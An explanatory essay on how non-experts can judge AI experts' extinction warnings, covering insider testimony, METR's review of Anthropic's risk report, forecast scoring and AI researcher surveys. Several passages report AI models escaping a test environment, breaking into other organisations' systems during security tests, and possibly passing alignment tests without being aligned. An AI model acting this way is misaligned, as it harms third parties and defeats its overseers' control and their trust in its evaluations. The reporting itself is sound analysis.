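Coxon's best-known line, about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade, described what people building AI believe. Comic Sands' headline, *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), left those people out, which made the line look like his own forecast. He may well share the belief, but he was far better placed to report it than to know whether it is true.

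| Claim | How Coxon could know | Who else could check |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | He worked with some of them at two companies | Anyone who could survey staff anonymously |
| They carry on because they expect a rival to move faster | From colleagues and his own experience | Other current and former staff |
| Safety work is inadequate to the pressure on it | In part, since he worked on pretraining | Alignment staff and outside reviewers |
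| Neither company is acting responsibly | He saw some of their conduct, but "responsibly" is a judgement | Outside reviewers, as far as the conduct goes |
| AI could in fact kill everyone by the end of the decade | No special access | Nobody yet |

Coxon has first-hand but limited knowledge of what his colleagues believe. He knew only some of them, and worried people may seek out others who share the worry. Hubinger, who works in the part of the company that studies the danger, backed him up the next day, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Readers still can't tell from his "we" how many employees agree.

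Hubinger is the better source on safety work because he leads Anthropic's alignment research. Most headlines used his estimate that the chance of extinction is more than 10 percent, but readers learn more from his statement that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He would know whether the company has a plan because he is responsible for finding one, whereas his extinction estimate is a judgement about a future he can't observe.

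Ball concentrates on the forecasts. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to the recent hacking by an OpenAI model. Ball says he could have made up that story himself, without inside knowledge. He also complains that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at his number, which looked to Ball "plucked out of thin air".

Both complaints are fair but limited. Coxon's three years in pretraining gave him experience building models, but they don't show that he can predict how models will affect the world. Hubinger's short reply didn't explain how he arrived at his number. He may have had reasons, since alignment researchers have published long arguments for their worries, but someone who read only the reply had none to weigh.

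Ball's objections do not cast doubt on what Coxon witnessed, and part of his column supports it. He quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says the OpenAI model got out because engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left it a route to the internet. In her view, OpenAI lacked proper security. If she is right, the incident is weaker evidence that AI is escaping human control, but good evidence for Coxon's charge that companies are behaving carelessly.

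Ball is a science writer and doesn't build AI systems, so on technical questions his own word counts for less than Mitchell's. But nobody needs technical training to notice that someone has given a number without a method.

### Who gains from a warning

An expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to fund research on the drugs they expect to do well. Either way, so few company-funded studies criticise the drug that a reader learns little from one that doesn't and much more from one that does.

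To apply this to AI, readers must work out which statements serve the speaker's interests. Ball says that many people who warn of extinction seem to believe what they say, and he counts Coxon and Hubinger among them. But he suggests that alarm can serve as salesmanship, since a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful. He also cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, who says that talk of existential threats may obscure existing dangers, whether or not anyone intends it.

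The charge of salesmanship fits some statements better than others. An investor could be impressed by "Our product may soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity," but much less so by "We have no plan for controlling it," which Hubinger said while still working for the company. The charge is also weaker against Coxon, who no longer had a product to sell.

Resigning also has a cost, and people seldom pay much to say things they don't believe. Coxon's departure is therefore good evidence that he is sincere, but an example with invented numbers shows that sincerity can add only so much. Suppose a sincere insider would issue a warning with a probability of 80 percent if the danger is real and 40 percent if it is not, since honest people make mistakes. An insincere insider would issue it either way. A reader who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the insider is sincere can work out how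 likely the warning was:

- If the danger is real: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88
- If it is not: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64

The warning is about 1.4 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, which raises a credence of 10 percent to about 13 percent. If the resignation removes all doubt about sincerity, the warning is twice as likely (0.8 / 0.4), and the credence rises to about 18 percent. A bigger sacrifice couldn't raise the credence further unless people who give up more also tend to have better evidence.

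The size of Coxon's sacrifice is also uncertain. The fame that came with 104 million views is a kind of reward. A careful reader would also want to know whether he kept shares in either company, since he would then lose money if his warning led to strict regulation.

People outside the companies have interests too. Nonprofits that campaign against extinction depend on donors who fear it, and authors on both sides have books to sell. Researchers who study fraud or discrimination compete for attention and grants with those who study extinction. Goldman thinks a bias is especially hard for novices to detect when a whole field shares it. He warns that researchers may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders, because doing so helps them get funding. Both AI safety research and the study of AI's present harms could have this problem.

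Readers who look for motives will always find some. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed actions by the company that seemed inconsistent with its warnings. They included $500 billion in deals for computing power and dropping a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He added that people could find an ulterior motive for each of these too. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A suspicion that would fit anything a company might do can't help a reader judge what the company says. Readers are better served by finding someone who can examine the evidence and doesn't share the company's interests.

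### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low. Its first supporting claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Anthropic also included a review by its own model, Claude, which is not really an outside opinion.

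Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside opinion on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. Those abilities are growing, so the reassurance may not last.

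The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples, left out of the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested. Outsiders could not have learned this from the published report.

The review also offers some support, from people who had not resigned, for Coxon's view that safety work is inadequate. It neither confirms nor refutes Hubinger's estimate, because it covers the models Anthropic had in July 2026 and Hubinger was worried about future ones.

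An outside check can be useful even before the reviewers read anything. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

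Readers should look at the terms of such a review as well as its conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues called theirs "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have cut passages or blocked publication. If a company used that power against critics, only favorable reviews would appear, so a favorable review would be weak evidence. The reviewers state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions, and the criticism left in the text makes this easy to believe.

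METR's staff had much greater access for a later assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), they again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Although the evaluators had seen more evidence than Jurkovic and colleagues, readers had to take more of the evaluators' conclusions on trust.

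A novice faces the same problem in deciding whether METR deserves that trust. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that accountants' independence rules would probably bar METR from auditing Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR's published criticism is evidence that these ties haven't silenced it, but readers can't know what a reviewer with weaker ties would have written.

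An accountant also has agreed standards to apply, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. An honest and independent reviewer could therefore catch Anthropic overstating its evidence and still be unable to say how large the risk is.

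## Checking experts' past forecasts

There is no settled method for measuring how dangerous AI is, but readers can check experts' past forecasts. Goldman rates track records highly for this reason. Credentials and colleagues' praise, by contrast, are themselves expert opinions, which a novice also has to trust.

Goldman also argues that some successes are unlikely to be luck. A doctor who finds the right drug has chosen it from tens of thousands, and the engineers who landed a spacecraft on the moon could have followed countless wrong procedures. Most forecasts about AI are easier to get right by chance, because they only say whether something will happen by a certain date. Readers therefore need a good number of an expert's forecasts, and a way to score them, to tell skill from luck.

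### Two scoring rules

Scoring rules measure how far a forecast probability, such as 70 percent, was from the outcome, rather than marking the forecast simply right or wrong. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. On both, zero is perfect and higher is worse, though some writers reverse the scale.

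Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 2 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent.

| | Forecast of 2% | Forecast of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it happens | 0.98² = 0.960 | 0.90² = 0.810 |
| Logarithmic score if it happens | −ln 0.02 = 3.91 | −ln 0.10 = 2.30 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.02² = 0.0004 | 0.10² = 0.01 |
| Logarithmic score if it doesn't | −ln 0.98 = 0.02 | −ln 0.90 = 0.11 |

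If the event happens, both forecasters score badly, but the one who said 10 percent does better. The choice of scoring rule matters most for rare disasters. Someone who had given the event one chance in 10,000 would get a Brier score of 0.9998, hardly worse than the 2 percent forecaster's, but a much worse logarithmic score of 9.21. Someone who had called it impossible would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

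Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30 percent can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying so (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²), compared with 0.25 for saying 50 percent and 0.30 for saying zero.

A single forecast proves little about a forecaster's skill, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Even ten can be too few. If ten independent events each have a 10 percent chance of happening, there is a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them does. In that case, a forecaster who said 2 percent each time scores better on all ten than one who correctly said 10 percent.

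Huang's *Track Records* uses a computer simulation to show how short records can mislead. Simulated scientists estimated a coin's bias by tossing it, and each could see how well everyone's predictions had scored. When they also listened to the colleagues with the best scores, they were less accurate on average than when they relied only on their own tosses. Some early leaders had been lucky, and their mistakes spread. Listening improved accuracy when the scientists first waited for 50 tosses. Journalists who keep calling whoever made one striking prediction may spread a lucky person's views in the same way.

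Luck may explain why AI researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast better than those surveyed in 2022. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* suspected this, noting that the 2022 group had put several milestones five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached within months.

Nobody can score a vague prediction such as "AI will transform medicine". Predictions that say something is "likely" are little better, because readers have to supply a probability that the speaker never chose.

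### The first results of a forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were experts in subjects such as AI or nuclear war, and superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, but the two groups hardly changed each other's minds. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the answers to 38 questions were known by mid-2025.

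Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the outcomes that occurred, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
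| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The four results are not independent, because the rapid improvement of language models contributed to all of them. Together they therefore favour the experts by far less than the roughly 65 to 1 that a reader would get by multiplying the ratios. The experts also did badly, giving the actual outcomes about a one-in-four chance on average.

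Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

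Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. Individual participants still failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend either. Before being impressed by an expert's successful forecast, a reader can check whether extending the trend at the time would have given the same answer.

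### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd thinks readers would have done well to assume that whatever those leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

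| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
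| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent, which would give him a Brier score of 0.86. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of claims about AI, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

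A forecast with a deadline can score well even when its timing is far off. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If that happened in 2026, the forecast would get a respectable Brier score of 0.16, even though the solution came 14 years before the deadline.

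Todd chose the forecasts and graded his own, so he may have been generous, though he reports large misses of his own. A more serious limit is that the misses shared a cause. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters didn't know whether the faster pace would last. It did, so nearly everyone's forecasts were too slow. If progress stalled next year, the same people's forecasts might all be too fast.

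Forecasters who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Their forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test and about seven too high on a programming test. They expected three AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion.

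Forecasters also overestimated some things. Epoch AI's forecasters expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output yet. The claim that "almost everyone expected too little" is therefore true of what AI systems can do and what their makers earn, but not of every effect on society.

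### Hinton on radiologists and LeCun on tables

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the forecast as missed. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has admitted he was wrong about jobs.

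The ledger lists the forecast as "Radiologists obsolete", but Hinton predicted that software would outperform radiologists and advised people to stop training new ones. Software could be better at reading scans while hospitals still needed radiologists for the rest of the job. The advice was bad whether or not the prediction was right, because Hinton assumed that being better at one task would be enough to replace a profession.

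Yann LeCun made the opposite kind of mistake. In January 2022, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. He said that even a "GPT-5000" was "never going to learn about this". Within about a year, OpenAI's language models were correctly describing what happens to the object.

Hinton fears an AI catastrophe and LeCun thinks the chance is effectively zero, so each side can point to the other's mistake. Hinton was wrong about how quickly a technology would change a profession, and LeCun was wrong about what a model can learn from text. Neither mistake is much evidence about whether people could keep control of a superintelligent machine. But readers can conclude that both men have been too sure of themselves, and that either deserves less trust when he calls something obvious or impossible.

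### From capabilities to catastrophe

To estimate the risk from very powerful AI, a forecaster can multiply the chance that someone builds such a system by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if they do. Benchmark forecasts mainly test judgement about the first. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that AI experts and superforecasters in the tournament both put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90 percent, but the experts' estimate of extinction through AI was about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Almost all of that disagreement must therefore be about what happens after someone builds powerful AI.

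The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to doubt anyone who thinks the risk in the next ten years is low because powerful AI is decades away. It gives much less reason to doubt someone who expects powerful AI soon but thinks people will manage it.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

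The test could have missed a weak link. With at most 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 wouldn't reach statistical significance, and 38 questions, many not about AI, give only a rough measure of anyone's skill. But these data don't support claims that the best forecasters are the calm ones or the frightened ones. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

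Scoring the extinction forecasts themselves won't show whose estimate of the risk was better. Scores can be calculated only if humanity survives, and in that case the lowest forecast always scores best. If one person puts the risk at 2 percent and another puts it at 10 percent, the first will score better if humanity survives, even if 10 percent was the right estimate. A forecast for 2100 would also be scored far too late to inform decisions now.

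Some otherwise attractive methods can't be used to weigh experts' forecasts of extinction. *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction* (Herrmann, 2022) describes formulas that average experts' predictions and give less weight to those who have made bigger errors. Over a long series of predictions, such an average does almost as well as the best expert in the group. But the non-expert has to see how each prediction turned out, which is impossible for extinction because it could happen only once and nobody would be left to observe it.

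As a substitute, the tournament asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the people who did this best gave much lower estimates of the risk of extinction from any cause, and suggests that they may have understood their opponents' arguments best. They could also have done well because their own views were close to the average. People tend to assume that others think as they do, which helps someone with typical views predict the others without any special insight, but leads an outlier to predict them badly even if the outlier is right about the risk.

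Intermediate forecasts are more promising. In its survey, Epoch AI asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its own models during 2025. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, and OpenAI decided the answers by rating its own models. It also abolished a fourth category, persuasion, so the question about that category has no answer.

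More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one. But this question, too, is mostly about capabilities.

The most useful intermediate forecasts are about the steps a person thinks would lead to disaster or prevent it. Someone who expects AI systems to escape human control can forecast how many times agents will break out of test environments next year. Someone who trusts society to adapt can forecast how soon companies will fix the faults that let them out. If the two sides make different forecasts, the result is evidence about their reasons for worry or calm, but even an accurate forecast doesn't help a reader choose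 between them if both sides made it.

### Misreading a record

People who admire an expert tend to quote only the predictions that came true. Someone who makes 20 independent predictions, each with a 10 percent chance of coming true, has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one right. An interviewer may then introduce that person as the one who saw it coming. Before crediting an expert for a correct prediction, a reader should look for a list of the expert's predictions that someone made before the outcomes were known, or at least search for the expert's other predictions from the same year.

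Another mistake, which professionals also make, is to score a paraphrase of a forecast instead of the forecast itself. An online discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) gives an example. The institute had asked its expert panel what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a rapid path, and the average answer was 23 percent. The institute reported this as the probability of rapid progress, but restored the original wording after readers objected. Anyone who scored the first version in 2030 would have been judging the experts on a question they hadn't answered.

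It is also unfair to judge a whole camp by its most prominent member. Dan Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been* examines the record of Zitron, whom Luu calls the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen. In November 2024 Zitron said that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Its revenue then grew by 22 percent in 2025 and by 30 percent in the first half of 2026. This is a good reason to distrust Zitron's financial forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that society can respond to AI in stages doesn't depend on how Meta performs.

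The AI Forecast Ledger could lead readers into the same error about optimists. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects "the loudest public predictions", so the 20 percent success rate describes people who make bold claims in public. It also counts a forecast as a miss even if it comes true a few months late. For these reasons, the ledger can show mostly overconfidence in a period when, according to Todd, nearly everyone expected too little.

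## Finding out what AI experts as a group think

People whose forecasts make headlines may be unlike the rest of their field. Grey and Segerie list 11 well-known people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, from Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent to Yann LeCun's less than 0.01 percent. The median, or middle value, is 20 percent if we use the midpoint wherever someone gave a range. When AI researchers answered a similar question in a 2023 survey, their median was 5 percent. The comparison is rough, because the 11 had different events and time spans in mind and some aren't researchers. But a reader who saw only the well-known people's estimates would probably overestimate how worried the typical researcher is.

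### The AI Impacts surveys

Many of the press figures on what "AI researchers" think about extinction come from one series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 738 (17 percent) replied. For the next round, it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at any of five conferences or in one journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 replied, or 15 percent of those with working email addresses.

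Some respondents gave a probability for "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Others gave a probability for "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing that outcome. In 2023 a third group got the first question with "within the next 100 years" added. For a separate question, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then estimate how likely the long-run effect was to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

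| Question | Round | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | under half |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41–50% |
| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | at least half |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41–50% |
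| Extremely bad outcome | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Extremely bad outcome | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Some entries in the last column follow from the medians. If the median is 10 percent, at least half of respondents answered 10 percent or more, and if it is 5 percent, fewer than half did. Grace and colleagues report between 41.2 and 51.4 percent for the three direct questions of 2023, so the 51.4 percent figure must belong to the question about control.

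The means are much higher than the medians because a few people gave very high answers. If five researchers answer 0, 2, 5, 10 and 64 percent, for example, their median is 5 percent and their mean is 16.2 percent, the same as for the 1,321 people who answered in 2023. The median better represents a typical researcher, while the mean also reflects how worried the most worried people are.

Reporters have confused the mean with the median. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* gives the median, 5 percent, as the mean. Grey and Segerie quote the actual mean, 14.4 percent, from the same survey, so a reader who met both figures might think two surveys had disagreed. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, AI Impacts warns against another mistake, reading "median 5%" as meaning that 5 percent of researchers expect disaster.

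People who were asked about extinction through loss of control of AI gave higher probabilities than people who were asked about extinction through AI in general. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. In 2022 AI Impacts thought the gap might be due to chance, because different people had answered each question. The same gap appeared in 2023 with far more people, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a particular route to disaster may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

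Wording mattered even more when the survey asked about dates. The 2023 group's combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2116, even though these are nearly the same achievement. Grace and colleagues conclude that even a group's combined answer to one question may be a poor guide to the truth.

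### "Half of AI researchers"

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers of the New York Times to imagine boarding a plane that half its engineers think has a 10 percent chance of crashing. They then said that half of the more than 700 researchers who took a survey about AI had put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more. In a talk called *The AI Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin shortened this to say that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI.

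The claim has a basis in the 2022 round, where the median answer to the question about control was 10 percent, so at least half of those who answered gave 10 percent or more. But that question had 162 respondents, and the figure of more than 700 counted everyone who replied to any part of the survey. The talk also left out disempowerment, which the question covered along with extinction, and the newspaper article applied the result to AI in general, for which the median was 5 percent. A similar figure, 48 percent of respondents, comes from the question about extremely bad outcomes, which named extinction only as an example.

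The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell checked the claim in April 2023 and pointed out that "half" came to about 81 people. The small number is the lesser problem, because AI Impacts had chosen at random who got which question, and a random sample of 162 would usually measure a share near one half to within about eight percentage points. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts asked a new, larger group the same question, and 51 percent of 661 people put the chance at 10 percent or more.

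A faithful version would be that between four and five in ten of the researchers who replied in 2023 gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, and slightly more did so when the question named loss of control. Even Grace and colleagues once mistakenly write "greater than" 10 percent where their chart has "10% or higher". Since people like round numbers, many will have answered exactly 10 percent, and leaving them out could noticeably change the share.

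Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, also acknowledges in her October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods that nobody knows how much of each person's probability was for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other kinds of catastrophe, and Grace has the impression that AI researchers often worry more about those. She accepts that "risk of extinction" can therefore be a misleading summary.

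### The people who didn't reply

The survey had a response rate of 15 percent, so its percentages are informative only if the people who replied resemble those who didn't. On the question about control, 51.4 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more. If none of the nonrespondents would have done so, the true share would be about 8 percent (0.15 × 0.514). If all of them would have, it would be about 93 percent.

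Grace gives several reasons to think that the respondents roughly represent AI experts as a group. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, and AI Impacts offered everyone $50. About 95 percent of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people can have quit when they saw the word "extinction". Among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median risk estimate was still 5 percent. That group includes hardly any worried specialists, so they can't have produced the figure.

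Grace is defending her own survey, but readers can check these arguments without trusting her. The last one also gives readers a reason to put less weight on the result. If people who can't remember thinking about a subject give the same answer as everyone else, the 5 percent may fairly represent researchers' opinion but reflect little expertise.

Some groups that were less likely to reply to the survey also answered differently. Women were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average researcher, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied for their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, but they gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment. These two biases affect the result in different directions, and neither is big enough that correcting for it would bring the 5 percent figure near zero.

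### Newer evidence

The 2023 round is out of date. Its respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as those with a Millennium Prize, but AI solved one within about three years. Since they were so wrong about the pace, they may also have changed their minds about the danger. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" when Grace wrote her defence.

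More recently, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of all people die within five years. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

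| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A headline could truthfully give the experts' estimate for this century as either 2 percent, which assumes slow progress, or 10 percent, which assumes rapid progress. An overall figure would depend on how likely rapid progress is. Someone who gave rapid progress a one in four chance, and otherwise expected slow progress, would estimate 4 percent (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2). That figure and the 5 percent from the 2023 AI Impacts survey describe different events. The panel's catastrophe could leave nine-tenths of humanity alive, and the AI Impacts questions also covered a future in which everyone survives but has lost all power.

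The panel's answers depend heavily on how bad the event is. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70 percent, and members of the public gave 35. Superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about extinction in the institute's earlier tournament, but they were slightly more worried than experts about this smaller disaster.

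These results help show how a quoted expert compares with the rest of the field. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) is one of many reports of Evan Hubinger's estimate, which covers the next ten years. Anyone who held that view in 2023 would have had to answer at least 10 percent when asked about the next 100 years, and fewer than half of respondents did. Most of those who did were not necessarily expecting the danger within ten years. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 5 percent chance of a much less complete catastrophe by 2050, even in the rapid scenario. Hubinger is clearly more worried than the typical expert, though far from alone.

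Hubinger's position in the group doesn't show that he is wrong, since he studies the problem for a living and many respondents had hardly thought about it. But it does show that "an expert says more than 10 percent" and "experts say more than 10 percent" are different claims. LeCun's near-zero estimate is less unusual than it sounds. In 2022 a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while in 2023 only a tenth put it at 25 percent or more.

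Other surveys define the group differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the views of 272 people with experience of "identifying, assessing, or addressing harms associated with artificial intelligence". Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions, and they rated only the risks they felt they knew enough about. They will have thought more about harm than the average conference author, but people who think the dangers are overblown are less likely to take such jobs.

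*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries. They answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words. According to the rest of the article's title, existential risk doesn't concern them. But their answers show only what came to mind first. A researcher can think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about false information, which is already here. Grace puts the survey's response rate at 4 percent.

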